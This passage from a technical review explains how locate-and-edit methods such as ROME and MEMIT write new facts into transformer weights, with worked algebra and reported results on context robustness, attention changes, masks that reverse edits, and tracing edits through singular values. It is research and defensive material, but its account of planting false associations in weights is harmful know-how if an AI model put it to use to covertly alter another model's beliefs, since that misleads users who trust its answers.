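The vector $v_* - Wk_*$ is the full change the edit makes at its own key, and $s$ is the share of that change that the layer writes at the new key. "Key overlap" is this reference's own name for $s$. Hu, Cao and colleagues had already derived the same ratio in *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) to measure how much an edit to one fact disturbs another.

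The size of the edit's contribution to the layer's output can vary, and its sign reverses if $s$ is negative, but it always lies along the same line. The change in the weights responds only to the direction $C^{-1}k_*$, so it contains information about the edited subject's key. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) exploits this in an attack.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Take

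$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

Before the edit, the layer returns $(1,1)$ for $k_*$, so the full change is $(3,0)-(1,1) = (2,-1)$. The vector $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(1, 0.25)$, and its dot product with $k_*$ is 1.25. Hence $\Lambda = (2,-1)/1.25 = (1.6, -0.8)$, and

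$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1.6\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.25\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.6&0.4\\-0.8&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix returns $(3,0)$ for $k_*$, as it should. Now let context shift the key to $k = (0.6, 1.2)$. The overlap is $(0.6 + 0.25 \times 1.2)/1.25 = 0.72$, and the output is

$$W'k = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\1.2\end{pmatrix} + 0.72\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.04\\0.48\end{pmatrix}$$

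The direction of the shift matters as well as its size. The key $(1.2, 0.6)$ is as far from $k_*$ as $(0.6, 1.2)$, but its overlap is 1.08, so the layer writes slightly more than the full edit. The difference comes from $C$, because the second coordinate varies more in ordinary text and the edit therefore gives it a quarter of the first coordinate's weight. Reducing the first coordinate removes more of the edit than reducing the second by the same amount.

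Yan and colleagues stress that an edit of this kind adds to what the layer stored before and doesn't replace it. At $k_*$, the added term contains $-Wk_*$, which exactly cancels the old output. At any other key $k$, the old output is $Wk$ and the cancelling term is $-sWk_*$, which leaves a remainder of $Wk - sWk_*$. In the example, the remainder is $(0.6,1.2) - 0.72\,(1,1) = (-0.12, 0.48)$. In a real model, it could include part of whatever used to lead to "Paris".

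The model's answer depends on whether the overlap is large enough to put "Rome" ahead of "Paris", so an overlap of 0.72 doesn't mean that the model answers "Rome" 72% of the time. Suppose that "Paris" led "Rome" by 4 points before the edit and that the full edit moves the difference by 10 points. If everything above the edited layer responded in proportion to the overlap $s$, "Rome" would win whenever $10s$ exceeded 4, or at any overlap above 0.4. Yan and colleagues derive a condition of this form for a simplified model in which the edited layer reaches the output through a single attention layer. ROME writes large values, and a longer $v_*$ can put "Rome" ahead at a lower overlap.

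### Which text can change the key

Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only text before the subject can change its key. It does so through attention in the layers up to and including the edited one. In GPT-J, ROME edits the sixth layer by default (layer 5, counting from 0), so only the first few attention blocks can affect the key. Key overlap doesn't measure what happens after the edit changes the vector at "Tower", where higher layers can still alter that vector and later heads can attend to it less.

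In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the relation comes after the subject. The key at "Tower" is therefore the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city, its architect or its height, and the layer writes the full edit every time. Later heads must extract the location only when the prompt is about the city. This probably contributes to the damage that ROME does to other facts about the same subject. If the relation comes first, as in "The city that is home to the Eiffel Tower is", it can shift the key, as any preceding text can.

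The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in Madrid. The Eiffel Tower is in" contains the subject twice, and the edited layer processes both mentions. The first "Tower" comes before "Madrid", so its key is unaffected by the false answer, and the layer writes as much of the edit there as it does for "The Eiffel Tower is in" alone. The false sentence can change the key only at the second "Tower". A contradicting context that names the subject therefore supplies the rival answer but also gives the model another position from which to retrieve the edited one.

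Word order also affects which keys the context can shift. In "Madrid is home to the Eiffel Tower. The Eiffel Tower is in", the rival answer, "Madrid", comes before both mentions of the tower and can shift the key at each one. A context that calls the tower "the city's famous iron landmark" without naming it adds no second "Tower".

### How far real keys shift

Yan and colleagues measured key overlap, which they call normalized whitened similarity, for 100 CounterFact subjects in unedited Llama-2 7B. When 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text came first, the overlap ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

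Yan and colleagues then edited 400 facts one at a time with ROME and counted an edit as successful if the edited answer was the model's top choice. All the edits succeeded on the original prompt, and 89.8% still succeeded after the long text. On zsRE, a set of factual questions, the drop was larger, from 92.1% to about 68%. Most edits therefore still worked despite a considerable loss of overlap. However, they don't report overlap and success for the same individual edits, so their results don't show at what overlap an edit typically fails.

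A flaw in ROME's own code led to a stronger test. Gupta and colleagues found that the released program departs from the published formula. It uses the averaged key $k_*$ in some places and the key from the bare prompt, $k_o$, in others:

$$W' - W = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_o}$$

This version returns $v_*$ exactly for the bare prompt's key instead of the average key. The two keys are usually similar, so the substitution does little harm. But if they are very different, the denominator approaches zero and the edit becomes very large at every ordinary key.

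Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, traced the worst cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to single-token subjects at the start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and in these models its key is unlike the keys of later tokens. In GPT-2 XL the denominator averaged 0.04 for such subjects, compared with 9.60 for others. A single edit could raise the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from about 69 to over 26,000.

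Using $k_*$ throughout prevented the collapse, but then only 5.19% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 30.59% in GPT-J worked on the bare prompt. The edit was in the weights, under a key that the bare prompt didn't produce. When Yang and colleagues put one of the random openings from the editing stage in front of the test prompt, success rose to 100% in both models. The weights and the question were the same, so the text in front of the subject must have made the difference.

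This is an extreme case. "Tower" is never the first token of "The Eiffel Tower". Llama and Mistral models avoid the problem because their tokenizers put a special token at the start of every input. A sentence about Madrid would presumably shift the key much less.

### MEMIT: many facts, one least-squares fit

ROME meets its constraint exactly, which suits a single fact. MEMIT drops the exact constraint and treats new associations as more pairs to fit by least squares, so it can insert thousands at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the exact constraint as the main difference between the two methods' objectives.

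Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, derive the update for one layer as follows. Let $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold the old keys and values, and $K_1$ and $V_1$ the new ones. The best fit $W + \Delta$ to all of them satisfies

$$(W+\Delta)(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top) = V_0K_0^\top + V_1K_1^\top$$

The old matrix already satisfied $WK_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top$. Subtracting this, and writing $C_0$ for $K_0K_0^\top$ and $R$ for the new associations' errors under the old weights, $V_1 - WK_1$, gives

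$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

MEMIT estimates $C_0$ as $\lambda$ times the average of $kk^\top$ over a sample of ordinary text. The overall scale doesn't cancel out of MEMIT's update, so $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets how much weight the old associations have relative to the new ones.

With a single new fact, the formula reduces to something close to ROME's. Let $q = k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*$. A standard identity for matrix inverses then gives the change in the output at a key $k$ as

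$$\Delta k = \frac{q}{1+q}\; s\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The key overlap $s$ is the same as before, but balancing the edit against old associations now scales it down even at $k_*$. In the worked example, with $C_0 = C$, $q$ is 1.25 and the layer applies 56% of the edit at $k_*$. At the shifted key $(0.6,1.2)$, it applies $0.56 \times 0.72 \approx 40\%$, and the output is $(1.4, 0.8)$. When MEMIT inserts many facts together, their keys also interact through $K_1K_1^\top$, so no single overlap describes the result.

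MEMIT makes up for the shortfall by editing several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first computes a target $z = h^L + \delta$ for the whole residual stream at "Tower" after the last edited layer $L$. Here $h^L$ is the unedited stream at that point, and $\delta$ is a vector optimized by gradient descent to make the model give the edited answer when the prompt follows each of a set of random openings.

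The algorithm then works upwards from the lowest layer. At each layer $l$ it recomputes the keys, measures the remaining gap between the stream at layer $L$ and the target, and asks the current layer to supply

$$r^l = \frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}$$

In GPT-J, MEMIT aims to spread the required change in the hidden state equally across layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 is meant to supply a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8, which is meant to supply the rest. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J at once, and the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time. When they applied ROME 10,000 times in a row instead, the model gave the new answer 21.0% of the time.

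### What several layers change about context

Each edited layer has its own key and therefore its own overlap. If a context shifted the key only in layer 5, a MEMIT edit would lose only that layer's part, whereas a ROME edit made there could fail. But the keys at successive layers all come from the same running vector at "Tower", so a context that shifts one probably shifts several. The losses can also build up. If layer 3 writes less than it did during editing, layer 4 receives a different input, and its key moves further from the one that MEMIT recorded.

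In Yan and colleagues' test with long unrelated text, MEMIT's edits survived slightly more often than ROME's (92% to 94%, compared with 90%). MEMIT edits more layers than ROME, but the two methods also differ in their objectives and in how they set targets, so the extra layers may not explain the difference.

The spread-out edit still depends on later attention, because all six edited MLPs in GPT-J write at "Tower" and an MLP can't move information to another token. As with ROME's $v_*$, gradient descent found the target $z$ by running the layers above on short random openings. Both targets are good only as long as those layers read "Tower" in much the same way as they did during the optimization.

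### Do the layers really share the work?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, examined how MEMIT divides an edit among layers. When an MLP changes the residual stream at layer 4, layers 5 to 8 transform that change. For small changes the transformation is approximately linear, so a change $\delta$ at layer $l$ arrives at layer $L$ as $J\delta$ for some matrix $J$. MEMIT computes the desired direction at layer $L$ and uses it unchanged at every lower layer. This would be exactly right only if $J$ preserved the direction of $\delta$, meaning $\delta$ was an eigenvector of $J$ with a positive eigenvalue, and there is no particular reason to expect that. The method still makes some progress as long as the angle between $J\delta$ and $\delta$ is less than 90 degrees.

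Liu and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where MEMIT edits layers 4 to 8. They measured how well each push kept its direction and how much of the original gap remained after each layer:

| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the push and its effect at layer 8 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
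| Gap left if all layers contributed equally | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Gap left with MEMIT | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Gap left with forward replay | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Under MEMIT, the first two layers together closed only 9% of the gap, while layer 8 closed about a third. Editing several layers still closed more of the gap than editing one. When Liu and colleagues edited only layer 8, 55% of the gap remained.

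Their alternative, forward replay, uses gradient descent to find a target at the first edited layer instead of the last, then runs the model forward from that target. The resulting states at layers 5 to 8 become the targets for those layers, so the targets are consistent with one another. This takes almost no extra computation. On CounterFact, the share of prompts on which the model generated the edited answer exactly rose from 94.3% with MEMIT to 99.8%. On paraphrases it rose from 48.0% to 61.0%, and the model's predictions on unrelated prompts changed less.

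An edit that nominally covers five layers depends mainly on one or two of them. With MEMIT, roughly three quarters of the progress came from layers 7 and 8, so a context that shifted the keys there would undo most of the edit. Forward replay makes most of the change at layer 4, where fewer attention blocks have mixed earlier text into the key, so a preceding sentence might disturb its edits less. This is a conjecture, because Liu and colleagues tested paraphrases and unrelated prompts, not contradicting contexts.

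### Why the subject's wording matters

ROME and MEMIT store an edit under a key derived from one particular name for the subject. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome may not apply to "the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built", because that phrase ends in a different token and produces a different key. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write ten alternative names for each subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". The keys for these names mostly had an overlap below 0.4 with the original key. ROME's success rate fell from 100% to between 61% and 63%, and MEMIT's fell from 99% to 73%. When the order of the subject's tokens was scrambled, ROME succeeded about 13% of the time and MEMIT about 31%.

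Yan and colleagues also tested a remedy, a small adapter trained to move the keys of alternative names towards $k_*$. With the adapter, ROME's success rose from 62.6% to 75.5% on alternative names not used to train the adapter, and from 61.0% to 88.0% on those used to train it. Much of the failure on alternative names therefore came from the keys.

After long unrelated text, the same adapter raised success only from 89.8% to between 91% and 92%, even though its training included keys from different contexts. Either the adapter failed to correct those keys, or much of the failure after long text has another cause, such as how much the later heads attend to the subject.

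An edit can also change the MLP's output for keys it wasn't meant to affect. Yan and colleagues found that a passage about career assists ending in "Kobe" produced a key close to that of "Michael Jordan", so an edit to Jordan could change the model's output about Kobe Bryant. Hu and colleagues computed overlaps between different facts in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Most overlaps were near zero, but a minority were much larger. Larger models generally had smaller overlaps. A single ROME edit does modest damage on average. On CounterFact prompts about similar subjects, GPT-2 XL assigned the correct answer the higher probability 78.1% of the time before editing and 75.4% afterwards.

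In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-2 XL so that it completed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer" instead of "dentist". The model still answered "dentist" when "tooth pain" or "odontalgia" replaced "toothache", so the edit depended on the wording. They conclude that MLP weights store patterns of token expression and not knowledge. The algebra of the edit would predict the same failure if the new wording's key had little overlap with the key for "toothache", regardless of whether what is stored is called knowledge.

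Another of their tests keeps the subject but changes the wording of the answer. After an edit that makes Anaxagoras's field of work linguistics, the model should also call him a linguist. ROME inserted facts of this kind into GPT-2 XL 99.8% of the time but did much worse when the answer had to be an occupation. Gradient descent chose $v_*$ to produce the word "linguistics" after one type of prompt, and the later layers may not turn the same vector into "linguist" after another. This is a more likely cause than a poor match between keys, because the subject's name is unchanged.

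### Why an edit works in one direction only

Meng and colleagues acknowledged in the ROME paper that their edits are directional. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

Niu and colleagues tested whether editing a country's capital also changes the reverse association, from city to country. After an edit that moved Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But when the prompt started from the city, it still matched Ottawa with Canada and Rome with Italy. Across two relations of this kind, ROME edits succeeded more than 96% of the time in the edited direction and far less often in reverse. Llama-2 7B showed the same pattern.

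The reverse prompt "Rome is the capital of" doesn't contain the edited subject, "Canada", so the edited layer never receives the key under which the new association is stored. The edit also doesn't change what the model recalls at "Ottawa". In the running example, an edit made at "Tower" likewise leaves the model's associations with "Paris" largely unchanged, including the one from Paris to the Eiffel Tower.

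## How attention carries an edited fact to the answer

An edit at "Tower" can't affect the next word until attention moves its result to the final token. Since 2024, researchers have looked inside edited models to see how this happens. Some argue from their findings that an edit makes later attention heads concentrate on the edited subject, which keeps the original fact from reaching the answer but doesn't remove it from the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) call this "hijacking attention" in *One Mask to Rule Them All*.

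Attention in late layers delivers the edited answer. It is less clear whether the heads attend more to the subject than before the edit, or whether the original association survives in a form the model could still use.

### More attention or different content

A head can add more to the score of "Rome" after an edit for two reasons. Let $A$ be the attention weight that the head gives to "Tower", and let $u$ be the number of points it would add to "Rome" if it attended to nothing else. Before the edit, the head adds $Au$ from this token. If the edit changes these values to $A'$ and $u'$, the change in the head's contribution is

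$$A'u' - Au = A\,(u' - u) + (A' - A)\,u'$$

The term $A(u'-u)$ is the gain from new content at the old attention weight, and $(A'-A)u'$ is the gain from extra attention. Suppose the edit raises $u$ from 1 to 11 and $A$ from 0.2 to 0.4. The head's contribution then grows by 4.2 points, from 0.2 to 4.4, with 2.0 points coming from the new content and 2.2 from the extra attention. If the attention weight had stayed at 0.2, the contribution would still have grown elevenfold, to 2.2 points.

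Measuring only the head's output can't distinguish these cases. The difference matters when the prompt contains a competing answer, because extra attention to "Tower" reduces attention to other tokens, whereas new content at "Tower" does not.

A long edit vector can also weaken the original fact even if the attention weights don't change. The model rescales the vector at every position to a standard length before each attention block. If the edit adds a very long vector at "Tower", everything else stored there, including any remaining information about Paris, becomes a smaller part of what the heads receive.

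### What the heads deliver after an edit

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, give an early example from small open models. They used ROME to make a model complete "Platform Controller Hub was created by" with "Intel". Before the edit, a head in layer 15 attended to "Controller", and its output read as "controller" through the logit lens. After the edit, its output read as "Intel". When they used ROME on various layers of GPT-2 medium, the new answer didn't reach its highest rank until a few layers after the edited one. Fine-tuning an MLP instead put the answer near the top of the ranking at the edited layer.

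ROME writes at the last subject token, which here belongs to "Hub", so this head may have moved its attention from "Controller" to "Hub". But the change in the head's output doesn't show how much its attention weights changed.

The edited model also gave the new answer to prompts where it was wrong. It completed "Windows server is created by" with "Intel". In another case, Yao and colleagues edited the model to change the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, then asked for the official currency of his home country. The model answered "China". The attention head that had extracted the currency before the edit now extracted the country. The vector that an edit writes seems to promote the edited answer even when the question calls for a different one.

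Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, measured such changes across whole models. They worked with GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B and compared four editors: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and IKE. IKE (in-context knowledge editing) leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt, together with 16 retrieved examples. For each attention block and each MLP, they measured how much its output changed the log-probability of an answer $y$ at the final token:

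$$C_{\ell}(y) = \log p(y \mid h + g_{\ell}) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream just before the component in layer $\ell$ adds its output $g_\ell$. Cao and colleagues measured how much each edit changed this score for both the edited answer and the original one. They averaged the changes over about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per editor, using facts that the unedited model had answered correctly.

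In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers accounted for most of the gain for the edited answer. In the middle layers, the contributions of both attention and MLPs to the original answer shrank or became negative. MLPs contributed almost nothing to the edited answer in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in Llama-2. The pattern was broadly similar for all four editing methods.

The role of attention is expected for ROME and MEMIT. The result for IKE is more informative because IKE produces a similar profile, even though its prompt contains the new answer and attention could simply copy it. This kind of attribution therefore can't show whether a model used an edit in its weights or an answer in its prompt.

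The fall in the original answer's contribution is also hard to interpret. Heads that used to extract "Paris" from "Tower" may no longer be able to, which lowers their contribution even if nothing acts against "Paris". Using log-probabilities adds to the difficulty, because probabilities sum to one. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.60 and "Rome" 0.01, and a head raises only the score of "Rome", bringing its probability to 0.90. The probability of "Paris" then falls to about 0.06, although its own score hasn't changed. Some of what Cao and colleagues call suppression could be this kind of competition.

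### Steering late attention instead of editing weights

Cao and colleagues used their results to design MEGA, a method that changes a model's internal vectors while it runs, without changing its weights. They record vectors at the final token for two sets of prompts, one representing the model's current behaviour and the other the desired behaviour. They reduce these vectors to 512 dimensions and fit a linear map from the first set to the second. A detector then checks whether each new prompt resembles the edited fact. If it does, MEGA applies the map to the attention outputs and the residual stream they feed into, over a range of middle and late layers.

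The tests on 120 CounterFact edits included two kinds of doubting prompt. The first contains the question and the edited answer, followed by a denial that the answer can be right and a request to think again. The second contains a challenge to the edited answer, an assertion of the original one, a line agreeing with that assertion and then the question again. The table shows the share of prompts on which each method succeeded, with GPT-2 XL first and Llama-2 7B second. SAKE is an earlier steering method that acts only on the last layer.

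| Method | Edit prompt | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts kept | Edited answer denied | Original answer asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% / 100% | 80% / 81% | 86% / 91% | 36% / 3% | 7% / 41% |
| MEMIT | 81% / 100% | 45% / 83% | 99% / 94% | 25% / 12% | 3% / 54% |
| IKE | 99% / 100% | 70% / 89% | 17% / 34% | 6% / 0% | 1% / 5% |
| SAKE | 99% / 98% | 85% / 83% | 83% / 84% | 99% / 92% | 99% / 96% |
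| MEGA | 99% / 99% | 93% / 91% | 87% / 89% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 97% |

ROME and MEMIT edits did badly on the doubting prompts, while MEGA almost always kept the edited answer. MEGA's advantage probably has little to do with choosing layers by attribution, because SAKE did nearly as well by changing only the last layer. MEGA and SAKE both act at the final token, after attention has brought in much of what the context says, so they can overwrite the context's effect. ROME's change comes much earlier, at the subject, and still has to compete with the context.

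The choice of layers mattered more when Cao and colleagues steered attention outputs alone. In GPT-2 XL, steering layers 15 to 40 inserted 98% of edits, compared with 16% to 18% for layers 0 to 25. But when they also steered the residual stream, the last 17 layers did as well as layers 15 to 40. Steering MLP outputs alone inserted at most about 4% of edits over any range of layers. We can infer little from this about the MLPs at "Tower", because MEGA's map comes from vectors at the final token.

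MEGA was less convincing on a set of 120 edits about well-known people and things, which tests whether an edit carries over to related facts. Some of the questions refer to the edited subject indirectly, such as by asking about the sibling of a record label's founder instead of naming the founder. MEGA answered 45% of these correctly in GPT-2 XL and 25% in Llama-2, while ROME answered at most 4%. But MEGA gave the edited answer only 80% and 82% of the time, compared with 96% and 99% for ROME. MEGA's training prompts for this test also included logical implications of each edit, which may explain some of its advantage on the indirect questions.

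### When heads do attend more to the edited subject

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured attention weights directly to explain why editing one fact damages others when the edited subject is in the prompt. Their main experiments used ROME on GPT-J with a set of 1,683 facts.

In one test, they asked the model about a different property of the edited subject, such as the Eiffel Tower's colour. In another, they stated the edited fact and then asked about a different subject, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". In both, they measured how often the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the edited one. After editing, this share fell from 79.7% to 11.9% on questions about other properties, and from 62.0% to 30.4% on questions about a different subject.

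Without the sentence in the prompt, the unedited model preferred the correct answer on 82.4% of the questions about other subjects. Adding the sentence lowered this share by about 20 percentage points before any edit, and the edit lowered it by another 32. When the prompt did not mention the edited subject, the share stayed at about 80% after the ROME edit.

Wang and colleagues measured what they call attention drift by comparing how the final token divided its attention before and after each edit. They summed the KL divergence between the two sets of weights over every head in the relevant layers. Greater drift correlated with a higher probability of the wrong, edited answer, at 0.62 for questions about other properties and 0.49 for questions about other subjects. Changes in attention to the last subject token predicted the error better than changes in attention to other tokens. The length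 of the edited hidden vector was a poorer predictor, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.01 respectively.

Wang and colleagues then ran the edited model on the same prompts, but replaced its attention weights in ten neighbouring layers with those of the unedited model. This changes $A$ but leaves the altered vector at the subject in place. The edited answer's probability fell by 54.0% on one test and 89.6% on the other, while the correct answer's probability rose by 28.6% and 739.2%. Extra attention to the edited subject therefore causes much of the damage to other facts.

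Their remedy, called Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty while ROME is searching for its new value vector. For a candidate vector $z$, the method minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(z) + \gamma \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h \in H_\ell} D_{\text{KL}}\big(A_{\ell,h} \,\|\, A^{z}_{\ell,h}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is ROME's usual objective, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $A_{\ell,h}$ and $A^{z}_{\ell,h}$ are the final token's attention weights in head $h$ without and with the candidate vector. Like that objective, the penalty is an average over random openings. It applies only to the heads in $H_\ell$, those that now attend to the last subject token more strongly than any head in that layer did before the edit. Penalizing every head gave worse results, which suggests that an edit needs, or at least benefits from, some changes in attention.

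In GPT-J, the penalty raised the share of correct preferences from 11.9% to 27.8% on questions about other properties, and from 30.4% to 49.4% on questions about other subjects. Both scores are still below the unedited model's. The edit still succeeded on 99.8% of its own prompts, but its success on paraphrases fell from 99.6% to 96.4%, and the edited answer's average probability on them fell from 77% to 54%. Llama-3-8B and GPT-NeoX also improved on both kinds of question.

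So edits can succeed without the most extreme changes in attention. To test whether they need any change in attention, Wang and colleagues made 100 ROME edits in GPT-2 XL while preventing gradient descent from using attention weights to improve the value vector. Gradient descent could improve the vector only through the content that heads would copy from it.

The edits split into two groups of roughly equal size. In one group, the edited answer still reached a probability above 0.95. These edits all succeeded on their own prompts and did less harm on the test with a different subject, where the correct answer won 40.3% of the time instead of 16.0%. In the other group, the success rate fell from 98.4% to 71.4%. Facts that were harder to edit in this way also showed more attention drift under ordinary ROME (correlation 0.75).

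Many edits therefore don't depend on optimizing the subject's vector to attract attention, though others do. But the restriction doesn't hold attention weights fixed. The vector still changes, so heads may attend to it more even though the search didn't optimize for this. A more direct test would be to run the edited model on the edit's own prompts with the unedited model's attention weights. Wang and colleagues used that substitution only to study damage to other facts.

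### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues claim more broadly that excess attention is the mechanism by which ROME and MEMIT edits succeed. They ask how changing one layer could be enough to replace the answer, since models can often recall a fact in several ways and compensate when one component fails. They propose that every edit depends on a common set of weights, whichever fact it changes.

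To find these weights, they trained a mask with one entry for each weight in the edited matrix. An entry of 1 keeps the weight and an entry of 0 removes it. For ROME, they prepared 3,000 edits, each with its own edited matrix, and applied the same mask to all of them. Only the mask could learn. During training its entries could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a threshold then turned them into zeros and ones. The loss was

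$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}} + \max(0,\; s - 0.10) + \max\big(0,\; 3 - [\log P(o) - \log P(o^*)]\big)$$

The KL term keeps the masked model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. The next term penalizes removing more than 10% of the weights, where $s$ is the share removed. The last term adds a penalty unless the original answer's log-probability exceeds the edited answer's by at least 3, which makes the original answer at least 20 times as probable.

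Holmov and colleagues tested the ROME masks on 1,700 edits that they hadn't used in training. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts at once, trained a mask on the last edited layer and tested it on a different batch of 1,000. They counted an edit as reversed if the original answer became more probable than the edited one. The last column shows how often the masked model's top answer matched the unedited model's.

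| Editor and model | Weights removed from the layer | Unseen edits reversed | Same top answer as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer at most 7.2% of the time, and usually less than 2%. A single mask could therefore undo most edits, including edits to facts it was not trained on. This is good evidence that edits to different facts have something in common.

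Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens to split the answer's score into contributions from each layer's MLP and attention, and found a common element, a rise in attention contributions above the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP's contribution rose from 0.13 for original facts in the unedited model to 4.55 for edited facts in the edited model. Attention contributions then rose sharply in the layers above. In Llama-3.2, the edited MLP's contribution grew only modestly, and attention contributions rose much later, in layers 19 to 21. MEMIT edits produced smaller changes at each edited layer but a similar rise in later attention contributions. In both models, the mask removed most or all of this rise, while most MLP contributions above the edit changed little.

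They call the rise "overattention", but they measured the attention blocks' output, not where the heads attended. In the earlier notation, they measured $Au$ and attributed the increase to $A$. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP writes a much stronger signal for the new answer, so the heads would deliver more of it even if their attention weights hadn't changed. Removing that signal with the mask would make the rise disappear whether or not the weights had changed. Wang and colleagues' measurements make it likely that attention increased somewhat, but they don't show how much of this rise that increase explains.

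The answer's final probability also raises doubt about how dominant the signal is. In GPT-2 XL, edited answers had an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for original answers before editing. In Llama-3.2, the corresponding averages were about 0.0002 and 0.00002. The edited answers were again more probable than the originals, but both were very improbable.

### What the mask removes

The mask sets whole weights to zero, which removes the original weights as well as the edit's changes to them. It could therefore reverse an edit by damaging the layer in a way that happens to favour the original answer.

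Random damage is an unlikely explanation, because the masked model usually returned to the unedited model's top answer. General language ability also held up fairly well. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits raised average perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. In Llama-3.2 after MEMIT, however, the mask raised perplexity from 10.8 to 12.5, so it caused some damage itself.

But the mask does more than erase the edit, since only 18% of the weights it removed were among those that ROME had changed most. Holmov and colleagues also tried simpler rules for choosing weights, and either set the chosen weights to zero or restored their pre-edit values. When they chose the largest weights in the edited matrix, zeroing them reversed far more edits than restoring them, so much of the reversal under that rule came from losing weights that the model had before the edit. The same comparison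 for the learned mask would show how much of its effect comes from removing the edit.

Another possible weakness is that the training and test edits come from the same ten relations, such as a person's native language, so the mask might have learned something about those relations rather than about editing in general. Holmov and colleagues therefore tested their ROME masks on 1,000 edits from ten other relations. In GPT-2 XL, the mask reversed 77% of these edits, compared with 82% for the training relations. In Llama-3.2, it reversed 59%, compared with 79%. The common structure therefore extends beyond the training relations, though some of the mask's success in Llama-3.2 seems specific to them.

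Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask active while making new ROME edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. ROME uses a fixed formula and doesn't search for alternative edits, so this drop may not support their conclusion that edits can't succeed without the masked weights. If the mask removes part of ROME's weight change, the layer no longer returns the value vector that ROME computed. An editor that took the mask into account might find a different solution. Testing a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop is specific to these weights.

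### Strong signals without extra attention

Edits may also succeed because the edited layers produce larger outputs. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to each of several models, in batches of 100. In Llama-3-8B, MEMIT increased the norm of the edited matrices, a measure of their overall size, to more than ten times its original value. Gupta and colleagues argue that matrices with larger norms produce larger outputs, which let the edited layers override information from the rest of the model. They call this "importance hacking", and it doesn't require any attention head to change its attention weights.

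Growth on that scale comes from thousands of edits, but Gupta and colleagues also found that the search for each new value vector continues longer than necessary. With a version of ROME that edits in batches, edited facts in GPT-2 XL had an average probability of 0.98, compared with 0.39 for facts the model already knew. Stopping the search as soon as the edited answer ranked first lowered the average to 0.47. In Llama-3-8B, stopping early also raised the success rate after 10,000 edits from 85.0% to 93.0%. The overwhelming signal therefore results from how these methods search, and an edited answer can rank first without it.

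*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses singular value decomposition to show how much a single edit can stand out in the weights. This method writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered from largest to smallest. A ROME edit is itself rank-one, so if it is large enough, it should appear among the first few terms.

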